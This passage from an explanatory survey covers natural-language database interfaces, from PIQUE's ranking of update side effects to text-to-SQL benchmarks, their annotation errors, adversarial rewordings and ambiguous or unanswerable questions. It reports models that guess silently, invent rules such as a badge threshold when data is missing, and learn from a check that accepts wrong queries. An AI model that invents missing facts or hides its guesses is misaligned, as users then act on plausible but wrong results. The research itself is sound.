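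PIQUE assessed side effects by what could happen in any possible state of the database. If Brown had been the only person in Sales, options (a) and (b) would have produced identical lists, but PIQUE would still have ranked (b) higher, because changing a department's manager can affect other people. It needed only the schema to determine this. Each employee has one department, so an arrow runs from employees to departments. A change to a table cannot have side effects on the view if arrows lead from that table to every other table in the view. This is true of the employees table but not of the departments table.

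In the last phase, PIQUE carried out the best candidate, offered a choice if several tied, or explained why none would work. One user had listed only the Sales staff and then tried to give Smith employee number 103. PIQUE replied that Adams, who was in Inventory, already had that number. It included the department because the user might otherwise have wondered why Adams was not on the list.

PIQUE had two ways to carry out a request to replace Lasker with Kline as the vice president in charge of Sales. Lasker ran division I, which contained Sales and Inventory, and Kline and Hannan jointly ran division II. PIQUE could put Kline in charge of division I, which would also give Kline the Inventory department, or move Sales to division II, which would also make Hannan a vice president over Sales. Because both changes had side effects, PIQUE described them and asked the user which to make. Davidson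 and Kaplan call this request genuinely ambiguous, and by their definitions it is also pathological.

### Changes outside the user's view

PIQUE protected what the user had seen and treated the rest of the database as free to change. For the request about Brown it chose option (b) and listed the effects on the view as "None". The fuller tables that Davidson and Kaplan used for this run show what else happened to Brown:

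| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Sales | Marketing |
| Manager | Jones | Baker |
| Location | SF | LA |
| Division | I | II |
| Vice president | Lasker | Kline and Hannan |

The user asked for one of these changes. Option (a) would have given two other people the wrong manager but would not have moved anybody to another city. Which is worse depends on the company, so counting side effects on a two-column list cannot settle it.

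In another of Davidson and Kaplan's examples, a user listed the employees' locations and asked to move Adams from SD to LA. PIQUE transferred Adams from Inventory to Marketing, because the schema marked Inventory's location as static, which ruled out relocating the whole department. Davidson and Kaplan say that this fulfilled the request exactly. But the user had asked only for a change of city, and Adams now worked in a different department, under Baker instead of Fisher. A better reply would have been that the database could not record the move without changing Adams's department.

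Forbidding all side effects wouldn't have worked either. If PIQUE had allowed only Brown's manager to change, much as EXACT protected the rest of the phone's state, it could not have carried out the request, because either Brown's department or the manager of Sales had to change. Some present-day tests of agents compare the final state of the whole database with an expected state, but someone must first decide which changes are acceptable.

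Asking the user helps only if the question mentions the change that matters. In the Lasker case, PIQUE described each option by its effects on the list of vice presidents and departments, but did not mention that the second option moved Sales into another division. The omission was deliberate, because Davidson and Kaplan wanted explanations to use only concepts the user had already met. This made the explanations easy to understand, but the user could approve a reorganisation without knowing it.

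The evidence for PIQUE consists of worked examples. Davidson and Kaplan claim that the ranking is sufficient in most cases, but report no user trial or accuracy figures. The prototype handled only deletions and replacements, in very limited English. Davidson and Kaplan acknowledge a definite risk of inappropriate actions, and some errors that no program could avoid. For instance, the user might have meant that the company should fire Brown and that Baker should hire a different Brown. Kaplan and Davidson had already conceded in *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* (1981), which describes the pilot version, that there was no obvious reason to think their rules optimal or complete.

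### Verbs, buildings and clubs

PIQUE relied on general rules so that it could be used with a new database without anyone describing the business to it. Its critics thought it needed that knowledge of the business. Salveter and Maier, in *Natural Language Database Updates* (1982), pointed out that its verbs were little more than synonyms for database operations. The pilot version could translate a request to delete something only into deletions. But cancelling an appointment may also require sending a message to the other person, and ranking the candidate translations could not produce that step because they contained only deletions.

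Salveter and Maier proposed storing a "verbgraph" for each meaning of a verb, a diagram of the variants of an action and the information each one needs. Given "Schedule an appointment with James Parker on April 13", the program would find that Parker works for the company, so it must also enter the meeting in his diary and send a message. It would then ask where the meeting will be, to find out whether to reserve a room, and whether to notify the user's supervisor. This shows the user the consequences of the action, including some they might have forgotten. However, somebody has to draw a graph for every action. Salveter and Maier also admit that choosing the right meaning of a verb is very difficult.

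Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University made the sharpest attack on minimal disruption in *Is There Natural Language after Data Bases?* (1984), which considers the request "The sales building should house the marketing people and vice versa". Carbonell argues that the smallest change to the database would be to move each building to the other's site, because that alters only two records. The example is a little unfair to PIQUE, which counted changes to the user's view rather than altered records. By 1983, PIQUE could also rank the move last among the permitted changes if the schema marked a building's location as static. But someone has to think of adding that label, and the label doesn't record why buildings stay put. Carbonell concluded that an interface needs a model of actions, including their preconditions and consequences.

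Database theorists were working on the same problem outside natural-language interfaces. Masunaga, in *A Relational Database View Update Translation Mechanism* (1984), summarises strict criteria that Dayal and Bernstein had proposed. A change must alter the view exactly as requested, make no unnecessary changes to the tables, and have only one possible translation. Under these criteria, the system would accept the request about Brown, because only option (b) meets the first criterion, and refuse the request about Lasker, because neither option does. Refusal is safe, but the criteria also block reasonable requests that have two acceptable translations.

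Masunaga preferred to resolve such ambiguities with stored knowledge or by asking the user. In one of the paper's examples, a view lists employees who belong to the soccer club but not the tennis club, and a user deletes an employee from it. The employee may have left the soccer club, joined the tennis club or done both. If the employee joined the tennis club, the correct translation of the deletion is an insertion, which the pilot version of PIQUE would never have produced.

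A system can also ask someone who knows the database how to handle changes, before any user types a request. In *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (1986), Keller has the database administrator answer a series of questions when setting up a view. One asks whether deleting an entry from the view should delete the underlying row or only change a value so that the row no longer appears. In Keller's example of two managers with similar views, a deletion by a manager in New York should remove the row, but a deletion by the manager of a baseball team should only change it, presumably because a player who leaves the team still works for the company. The administrator can also forbid deletions altogether. Keller concedes that the questions are worthwhile only for views that people use repeatedly. A natural-language interface creates a new view with almost every question,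 and for such views Keller refers back to Davidson's ranking rules.

The problem is still open. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States* gives a small example in which two views display the same stored number, 5. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (2026) distinguishes two requests a user might be making by changing the first view to 7. If the user doesn't care about the second view, the system can store 7 and both views will show it. If the user wants the second view to stay at 5, the request is impossible. "Change Brown's manager" similarly doesn't specify whether Brown's department, location and division must stay the same.

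A more informative reply would at least have exposed the original mistake. Androutsopoulos and colleagues show that ASK, the system that spelled out its users' pronouns, also reported what it had changed. When told that the home port of a ship called the Tokyo Maru was Hong Kong, it replied that Hong Kong had replaced Yokohama. A ship has one home port but can carry several cargoes, so when told that the ship's cargo was coal, ASK kept grain on the list and replied that it had added coal. A user who meant that coal had replaced the grain could see the error at once.

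That user would then want to take the change back. Carbonell, working on an interface to an operating system, noticed people typing things like "Oops, I meant to copy" followed by the name of another file. There was no "oops" command, so to obey, the program would have to work out which earlier action the user regretted, reverse it and repeat it with the right file.

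## Learned translators and the measurement of their accuracy, 2017 to 2026

PRECISE answered only questions that fitted its rules, and its builders could prove properties of those answers. The systems that replaced it learn from examples and attempt almost any question, but their answers come without such proofs. Researchers judge these systems by their average accuracy, the share of test questions they answer correctly.

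### From grammars to training data

To build a learned translator, researchers collect thousands of questions, each paired with an SQL query written by a person, and adjust a model's internal numbers until its output resembles those queries. In the neural designs that Dave and colleagues describe, an encoder converts the question and the schema into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the query one piece at a time. Researchers added parts to deal with particular weaknesses. Schema linking, for instance, works out which words in the question refer to which tables and columns, as PRECISE did with its lexicon.

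Learned translators removed the worst burden of the older interfaces, the need to spend months writing a grammar for each database or to interview its administrator. A trained model could attempt queries on a database it had never seen if given its schema. But learned translators have no definite vocabulary. PRECISE refused an unknown word, whereas a learned translator converts it into numbers like any other word and produces whichever query seems most probable.

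Large language models made the method easier still. A developer can use a general model without further training by putting the schema and a few worked examples in its prompt. Other developers train the model further on pairs of questions and queries. Since 2025 many of the strongest systems have also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes queries, software runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

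As the method changed, the goal shifted from avoiding wrong answers to raising average accuracy. On its geography questions, PRECISE answered 77.5% correctly and refused the rest. A learned system that answered all of them and got 85% right would rank higher on average accuracy, because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. But it would answer 15% of the questions wrongly, while PRECISE gave no wrong answers. The higher-ranked system would be better only if its users could recognise a wrong answer or didn't mind acting on one.

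### Harder benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions, each usually paired with a reference query written as its correct translation. Four benchmarks have shaped the field, and each removed something that had made its predecessor easy.

| Benchmark | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, 2017 | 80,654 questions on 24,241 Wikipedia tables | Simple queries, each on a single table |
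| Spider, 2018 | 10,181 questions on 200 databases | Joins, grouping and nested queries on unfamiliar databases |
| BIRD, 2023 | 12,751 questions on 95 databases, 33.4 GB in total | Large, messy data and specialist knowledge |
| Spider 2.0, 2024 | 632 tasks from business use | Databases often with over 1,000 columns, and several dialects of SQL |

GeoQuery, an older collection, has only about 880 questions, all on one database. WikiSQL was large enough to train neural networks, but its questions never require a join. It therefore doesn't cover questions like "which customers still owe us money?" when a shop keeps names and orders in separate tables. Spider added joins and tested systems on databases that were not in their training data.

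BIRD's databases contain values in the irregular formats that real organisations use. Many questions come with a note explaining a term. In one example from the BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the note explains that a loan requires the account type to be "owner", so the query must filter on that value. In March 2023 ChatGPT scored 39.3% on BIRD's hidden test questions with the notes and 26.8% without them. A shop manager will not attach such a note to a question, so scores with notes may overstate the accuracy of an interface that has no other source of definitions.

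Spider 2.0 tasks may require a system to explore the database, run trial queries and write more than 100 lines of SQL. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, reports on its *Spider 2.0* page that GPT-4o solved 86.6% of the original Spider but only 10.1% of the new tasks. DIN-SQL, a prompting method, reached 55.9% on BIRD with GPT-4 in 2023. With GPT-4o, it scored zero on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 with 547 questions on databases hosted by Snowflake.

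Those scores are now out of date. By the end of May 2026, the leading system on Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 90.31%. Progress on BIRD has been slower. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, put the top score on its leaderboard at 82% in August 2026, up from just below 70% in 2024. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the same benchmark. BIRD's tasks are simpler than Spider 2.0-Snow's, but its top score is now lower, partly because many of its reference answers are wrong.

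### Three ways to mark a query

The oldest measure, exact match, compares the generated query with the reference query as text. It is easy to apply but far too strict, because there are usually several ways to write the same query in SQL. If the reference query contains `amount > 50` and the model writes `NOT (amount <= 50)`, the model's query is marked wrong even though the two conditions are equivalent.

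Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query on the test database. For N questions, let Gᵢ be the generated query, Rᵢ the reference query and Dᵢ the database for question i. Then

EX = (1/N) × Σ [Gᵢ(Dᵢ) = Rᵢ(Dᵢ)]

where the bracket equals 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. This measure accepts every correct way of writing a query. It also accepts some wrong ones. Suppose the manager asks for orders above 50, and the model misses the difference between "above" and "at least":

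```sql
-- reference query
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount > 50;

-- generated query
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount >= 50;
```

The amounts in the shop's table are 40, 25, 60, 15 and 80. Both queries return orders 103 and 105, so the wrong one passes. It will keep giving correct answers until a customer places an order for exactly 50.

Test-suite accuracy was devised to catch such cases. The evaluator runs both queries on a whole set of databases, Sᵢ, and accepts the generated query only if the results agree every time:

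TS = (1/N) × Σ [Gᵢ(D) = Rᵢ(D) for every D in Sᵢ]

Adding one database with an order for exactly 50 would expose the mistake. But it is hard to know which rows to add, because random amounts might never include 50, and other mistakes show up only when a value is missing or a row appears twice. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates databases to expose such mistakes and shows the developer one on which the two queries disagree.

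The comparison of results can also be loose. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains that BIRD's official procedure turns each result into an unordered set of rows, so a list that names Marsh twice matches one that names Marsh once. If the manager asks for orders with the largest first, a list of the same orders in any sequence counts as correct.

Checking a query by comparing its results with the correct ones can miss mistakes that don't change the results on the data used. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 32.8% for this check during training. On the usual definition, that means the check accepted about one wrong query in three. Because the check was used to reward the model, these errors affect what the model learns as well as its final score. For example, a model rewarded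 for writing `>=` where the question called for `>` learns to make that mistake.

Both formulas compare the generated query with a reference query, not with the user's question, so even a test on a thousand databases cannot detect an error that the two queries share.

### Errors in the reference queries

In January 2026, a team at the University of Illinois published the most thorough check of these reference queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The team examined the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries and BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 questions that BIRD's makers had advertised as high-quality. Two of the Mini-Dev questions were duplicates, which left 498.

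An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model investigated each question by running its own queries on the database, then wrote a report. It flagged 274 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. Two researchers independently checked each one, the full team of four discussed any disagreements, and 228 were confirmed. The team then searched the same databases for further examples of the errors they had found, and added errors that experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier. The final count was 263 flawed examples out of 498 in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 out of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%).

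The researchers sorted the errors into four patterns. An example can fall under more than one.

| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or its note gets the subject matter wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous or leaves the form of the answer unclear | 78 | 18 |

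An example of faulty subject knowledge comes from a database of Californian schools. One question is which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The attached note equates these grades with "K-12", and the reference query ranks schools by K-12 enrolment. K-12 also includes kindergarten, so the query counts children it should exclude. A model that correctly excluded them could be marked wrong.

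Some of the flaws would hardly trouble an analyst, so a rate of 52.8% does not mean that 52.8% of the answers are false. In seven Spider 2.0 questions, for example, the marking required systems to strip quotation marks from the output, which the questions never mentioned. The count probably also leaves some errors out, because the reviewers did not examine every unflagged question from scratch, and the agent had missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise found. Judgment also affects such counts, since a companion paper by the same team, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow.

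Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026). They wrote software that checks whether a query fits a question without using a reference query. One method translates the SQL back into English and checks whether the meaning has changed, much as TQA did for its users. The other creates a small database, runs the query on it and checks the result. Their audit of Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark found that flawed labels caused over two-thirds of the apparent failures.

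### Common errors in queries

The audit is also a good catalogue of the ways a valid query can be wrong. People wrote these reference queries, and for BIRD, two annotators worked independently before an expert review.

| Error | Example from the audited queries |
|---|---|
| Wrong column | A question about the owner of a post looks up the users who edited it |
| Wrong join | A count of later patents citing an earlier one matches the wrong patent numbers |
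| Missing filter | A question about schools also includes school districts |
| Wrong unit or format | A search around a point on the map swaps latitude and longitude |
| Wrong date range | A period ends at midnight at the start of its last day, which loses the rest of that day |
| Duplicate rows | A join repeats records, and the query does not remove the copies |

All these queries run without an error message, and most return believable results. For example, the BIRD formula for a patient's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year, so it makes a patient born on 31 December 1990 36 years old on 1 January 2026, almost a year early. Most patients' ages look plausible, and a doctor who asked for everyone over a certain age would get a list with a few extra names.

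Test data can hide a format error, as in the earlier example of the order for exactly 50. One BIRD question asks for the slowest driver on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them as text, so it treats a lap of eleven minutes as faster than one of two minutes because 1 comes before 2. The original data did not expose the mistake, so the auditors added an invented driver with a lap of just over eleven minutes.

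Duplicate rows are easy to produce in the shop's tables. Okafor and Lindqvist have one unpaid order each, and Marsh has two. If the manager asks how many customers owe money, these two queries give different answers:

```sql
-- counts orders: 4
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders WHERE status = 'unpaid';

-- counts customers: 3
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE status = 'unpaid';
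```

BIRD's comparison ignores duplicates in a list of names, but if the reference query is correct, it would detect this error because the totals differ. In several BIRD questions, the reference query was wrong because the annotator had left out DISTINCT. SFT CodeS-15B, one of the systems that the Illinois team tested, also left it out in two of those questions and was marked correct.

### Re-testing the leaderboard

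To find out how much these errors distort the rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for their own tests. They corrected 48 of them, rewriting 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes, often more than one of these in the same example. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that a wrong query could no longer pass. They then ran 16 agents on the original and corrected samples, using every agent on the BIRD leaderboard with public code that they could get to work.

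Twelve agents scored higher and four scored lower, with relative changes ranging from -7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The former leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Twelve of CHESS's gains came from questions where the researchers had corrected only the reference query, and in most of those cases CHESS's original query had already been correct.

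The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The ranking on those original questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

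That second figure is imprecise. With 16 agents, a rough 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, and with 100 questions each answer counts for one percentage point, so agents with similar scores can easily change places. The correction also made some questions clearer, so part of the change reflects how well agents handle clear questions. The original leaderboard was still a poor guide, because a company that had picked its top agent would have passed over six that did better on the corrected questions.

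BIRD's developers have corrected their data more than once. After a clean-up in September 2023, GPT-4's score on the development set rose from 46.35% to 49.15%. They revised Mini-Dev in July 2025; the Illinois audit used the first version. In November 2025 they released a new development set after a team led by five doctoral researchers had reviewed every example. BIRD (2025) credits Arcwise and other users with reporting problems, describes ambiguity as inherent in natural language, and announces a future test in which systems can ask for clarification. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 68.97% on the revised set, the highest score among the models the developers tested with a common prompt.

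The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025, after the audit's 20 August cut-off. The audit's percentages therefore describe earlier versions of both benchmarks. Neither team appears to have published a direct reply. It would be useful to know how many of the 263 and 76 flawed examples the new releases fixed.

Correct training data also produce better translators. Zhu and Choi sampled about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples, had experts check each one two to four times, and corrected 61% of them. Training one model on the checked examples instead of BIRD's original data improved its accuracy by 11% to 16%. They then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, with an additional check on whether queries were equivalent and a reward for using the attached notes. Without that reward, models had tended to ignore the notes and rely on existing assumptions about the subject,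 which would be a problem in any company that defines a term such as "active customer" in its own way.

The new model reached 93.0% on a version of Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, choosing the most common result among 16 attempts. When the researchers also corrected the questions and notes, it reached 94.2%. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s on the version with only the queries corrected. AI has therefore reached the human score of 92.96%, though the comparison is indirect because the people took BIRD's original hidden test, and nobody knows how they would do on the corrected questions. The top score on the public leaderboard, 82%, understates what the best systems can do.

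### Rewordings that break the translation

A benchmark normally words each question in one way, but users word the same question differently. One manager might ask for "orders above 50" and another for "every order that came to more than 50", and both should get the same list.

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, looked for rewordings that keep the meaning but break the translation. They started only with questions that a model had answered correctly. A second model guessed at a weakness, such as confusion between similar columns, and changed the question or the schema to exploit it. A checking step rejected changes that altered the correct answer. If the model under test still succeeded, the process was repeated for up to three rounds. Tricks that worked were added to a list as the search went on.

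On average, the search found a failure for 76.98% of the BIRD questions and 58.45% of the Spider questions that the models had first answered correctly. The accuracy of the strongest of the three models on BIRD fell from 70.53% to 21.90%. A fixed list of weaknesses written by experts was less effective and found failures on about half of the BIRD questions.

These are worst-case figures. The software kept trying changes until one caused a failure, which took five to seven attempts on average on BIRD, and some changes were to the schema, which users do not write. A model judged whether each change preserved the meaning, so any mistakes it made could inflate the count, although the researchers checked its judgments against people's. The main tests used open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The percentages are therefore weak evidence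 of how often an ordinary rewording causes a failure in the best current system.

They do show that a correct answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that another wording will be answered correctly. MASQUE's users had the same problem, but MASQUE at least rejected wordings it could not handle. A learned translator may answer every wording, and a user who asks only once has no other answer to compare.

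### Accuracy and safety

A good score on a corrected benchmark is evidence that a system usually translates read requests correctly, even on databases it has not seen before. Most people would rightly prefer a system that scores 93% to one that scores 60%.

Errors accumulate across questions. If a manager prepares a budget from ten answers, each with a 93% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. If each answer has an 82% chance of being right, it falls to about 14%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a system that misinterprets "revenue" in one question will tend to misinterpret it in the next. This correlation makes a run of correct answers more likely, but it also means that the same mistake can appear in every monthly report.

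Execution accuracy also gives every failure the same weight. The manager loses only a minute when a query stops with an error message, but may put a wrong number in the budget when a query counts Marsh twice. Alrashed and colleagues call the second kind of failure deceptive because the data returned often look plausible enough to act on. Two systems could both score 90% and rank equally on a leaderboard even if one failed mostly with error messages and the other mostly with believable but wrong totals.

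The benchmarks leave some dangers untested. The audited Mini-Dev questions, for example, included no write requests. The benchmarks also don't record who is asking, so if a clerk asks for the director's salary and the system returns the right figure, the answer counts as correct.

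## Ambiguous and unanswerable questions, 2020 to 2026

The benchmarks that rank text-to-SQL systems pair each question with one reference query, but some questions have several correct translations and others have none. "Delete last month's unpaid orders" has two, and a system that always produces a query will choose one without telling the user. If a shop's database records only names and orders, "Which customers are unhappy with us?" has no correct translation, and such a system will invent some measure of unhappiness.

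### Definitions and types

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define both problems by counting correct queries. Let q be the question, D the database and K any extra knowledge the system has received, such as the notes attached to BIRD's questions. S is the set of valid queries on D, in which equivalent queries count once. Then

f(q, D, K) = {s ∈ S : s correctly answers q on D given K}

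The question is ambiguous if this set has two or more members and unanswerable if it is empty. Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results on some possible state of the database. They may still return the same results on today's data, so "last month" remains ambiguous even when both readings select the same orders.

The contents of K can change a question's type. Adding a note that "last month" means the previous calendar month rules out one of the two queries and makes the request answerable. Adding a second note with a different rule makes the request ambiguous again. The definition does not specify which readings are correct, and people disagree about that.

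Sullutrone and colleagues sort the causes into eight categories, taking most of their examples from a university database. The database has tables of students, teachers, courses and enrolments, and each student has a personal and an institutional email address. The questions below about email addresses and the weather are further examples.

| Category | Type | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
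| Structure ambiguity | Ambiguous | "List the professors and students in engineering" | "In engineering" may describe both groups or only the students |
| Semantic mapping ambiguity | Ambiguous | "List the students' email addresses" | Two columns fit |
| Lexical vagueness | Ambiguous | "List recent courses" | "Recent" has no cut-off date |
| Missing user knowledge | Ambiguous | "What are my courses?" | The system does not know who is asking |
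| Conflicting knowledge | Ambiguous | "Which students perform best?" | Two supplied notes define performance differently |
| Missing schema elements | Unanswerable | "List the administrative staff in the engineering department" | No table covers staff |
| Missing external knowledge | Unanswerable | "Show the grades in alphabetic notation" | No rule converts numbers to letters |
| Improper question | Unanswerable | "Will it rain tomorrow?" | The database has nothing to do with weather |

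The system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question and explain what is missing from an unanswerable one. "What are my courses?" counts as ambiguous because the correct query depends on who is asking. A real interface should get the user's identity from the login instead of asking for it, since a student could give somebody else's name.

The missing element can also be a link between tables. The university database lists teachers and courses but does not record who teaches what. A query can still join the two tables on their department columns. The result looks like a timetable, but it pairs every course with every teacher in its department.

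### From fixed dialogues to simulated users

Researchers first tested whether software could classify ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues published a test set for this task in 2020, and EHRSQL later included unanswerable questions about hospital records. AmbiQT (2023) paired each ambiguous question with competing SQL queries. AMBROSIA (2024) contains human-written questions with unclear scope, unclear attachment or vague words. PRACTIQ (2025) covers answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions in about 2,800 conversations. A single language model expanded each conversation to four turns.

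A conversation written in advance already contains the clarifying question and the user's reply, so the system under test only has to use that reply in its SQL. This doesn't test whether the system asks when it should, asks about the right thing, or handles an unhelpful reply well. To test those steps, researchers replaced the scripted conversation with a simulated user, a program that is given the user's intended meaning and reveals it only in response to a suitable question.

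BIRD-Interact (2026) has 600 tasks with such a user. According to the comparison by Sullutrone and colleagues, it includes follow-up requests and requests to change data, but every task is ambiguous. It therefore does not test whether a system asks needless questions about clear requests. ABISS includes all three types, but only as read requests. Neither benchmark covers an unanswerable write request, such as an instruction to delete every customer who has moved abroad when the database has no addresses.

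### The ABISS test

Three open-weight models of about 120 billion parameters wrote the ABISS questions for 22 databases taken from BIRD and Spider. For each ambiguous question, the model also wrote two intended meanings and an SQL query for each. Ten checks then filtered the candidates. The two queries had to return different results, and a different model had to reach each result when given the corresponding meaning. For each supposedly unanswerable question, the models tried to write a query anyway, and the software discarded the question if the judges accepted one. Just over a third of the candidates passed, leaving 5,855 questions, counting each meaning of an ambiguous question separately.

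Two experts checked 130 of the ABISS questions. They agreed with the assigned category in 91% of cases and found both readings of an ambiguous question natural in 84%. They judged only 83% of the reference queries correct, and 74% of those on BIRD databases. Absolute scores on ABISS are therefore rough, but comparisons between systems on the same questions are more reliable.

At each turn, the system under test can write SQL, ask a clarifying question or explain why it cannot answer. It may ask up to three questions. Three models vote on whether a question addresses the ambiguity. If it does, one of them answers from the hidden meaning. If the question is about a secondary detail, such as the sort order, the system gets that detail. An irrelevant question gets a fixed refusal. In an audit of 220 of these turns, people agreed with 94.6% of the votes, after weighting.

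The researchers tested nine open models with 7 to 125 billion parameters and one proprietary model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Every prompt described the three types of question and the right response to each. In two control runs, the systems either could not ask anything or learned the intended meaning at the start. The table shows average execution accuracy on ambiguous questions when the systems also knew the correct category:

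| | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Questions allowed | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Meaning given in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The scores in the top row are low partly because many systems declined to answer when they could not ask for clarification. Even so, asking recovered most of the accuracy lost to ambiguity.

### Ambiguities that models miss

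In real use, questions don't come labelled as answerable, unanswerable or ambiguous. When the models had to classify the questions themselves, they mislabelled only 1% to 2% of the answerable questions and 11% to 15% of the unanswerable ones, but mistook about half of the ambiguous ones for answerable. On the BIRD databases, they scored 53.7% on ambiguous questions when they used their own labels and 64.6% when given the correct ones.

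Nearly all of that gain came from questions the models had misclassified. When a model had labelled an ambiguous question answerable, it asked for clarification in 15% of conversations, compared with 80% when it was given the correct label. The better classifiers acted more consistently on their own wrong labels. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, asked for clarification in 3.0% of such conversations, compared with 59.6% on the same questions when given the correct label.

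Models usually noticed vague words, conflicting notes and expressions such as "my", but they noticed structural ambiguity in at most a quarter of conversations. A vague word like "recent" is visible in the text, but no single word in "professors and students in engineering" shows that "in engineering" could describe both groups or only the students. MASQUE's designers had the same trouble with "employees in the division making shoes".

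Once the simulated user had given a relevant reply, the models' accuracy was on average within 3 points of their accuracy when the meaning was provided in advance. At most 0.9% of their answers then followed the wrong reading, compared with 31% to 37% of answers given without asking. However, the models often failed to obtain the clarification, and they rarely recovered from a poor first question. They later received a relevant reply in only 7% of cases when the first question concerned a secondary detail, and in 17% when it missed the point altogether.

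Models that answered without asking tended to choose the same reading. Sullutrone and colleagues examined 259 ambiguous questions on which at least five models each clearly favoured one reading. On average, 94% of those models favoured the same one, compared with 64% expected by chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that both have understood the user, and users who mean the less common reading lose out. When models worked from their own labels, they scored 40.3% on questions with unclear attachment, but served both simulated users of the same question in only 8.7% of cases.

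An interface can sometimes return results for both readings instead of asking the user which one they meant. Almost 30% of the correct answers about similarly named columns included both columns. This is reasonable for a list of email addresses, and some interfaces deliberately show users several readings. It does not work for a deletion, because deleting the orders that fit either reading would remove some the user wanted to keep.

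### Guesses about missing information

Unanswerable questions caused fewer failures, but the wrong answers looked convincing. Without any label, the models ended with an SQL query in about a third of conversations where external knowledge or relationships were missing. When external knowledge was missing, 64% of the queries contained a number found in neither the question nor the notes. One query assumed that a "gold badge" required a reputation of at least 1,000. About 78% of such answers returned rows, so the user would have seen an ordinary table with no sign that the model had invented the rule behind it.

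Asking a clarifying question first made models more likely to write SQL for unanswerable questions. The simulated user gave the same refusal to every clarifying question about them. After such a refusal, models still wrote SQL in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% for the same questions when they could not ask. The prompt allowed models to assume what the user most plausibly meant, but not to assume information that the database lacked, and they apparently took the lack of a useful reply to mean that they could guess.

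The 51% figure depends on an unusually unhelpful user. A real teacher might supply the missing grade scale or say that none exists. But real users can also be vague, mistaken or impatient, or change their minds halfway through, and ABISS simulates none of this. A manager who replies "just give me the list" puts a model in much the same position as the fixed refusal does.

### Whether models ask without instructions

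All ABISS systems had instructions to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Without a category label, they opened with a clarifying question in roughly 60% of ambiguous cases. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models without such instructions on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. The models almost always answered directly. Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

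When the researchers instead asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers concluded that models recognise ambiguity but do not reveal it in their answers. Those percentages overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from clear ones.

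Su and Cardie also found that models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included relevant passages from Wikipedia. A database schema might have a similar effect by making a question look answerable, though this experiment did not show that. The models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which were old by late 2026. Developers can cautiously conclude that an interface needs explicit instructions to ask for clarification, and that it will still miss many ambiguities with instructions alone.

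More reasoning does not necessarily help models abstain from unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on two existing benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, including school mathematics problems with an essential fact missing. The models abstained less reliably than people did. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also larger than in versions of the same models without the reasoning training. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. Training that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average in four small models. These were not database tasks, but the failure resembles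 the guesses that followed a refusal in ABISS.

### When a question is worth asking

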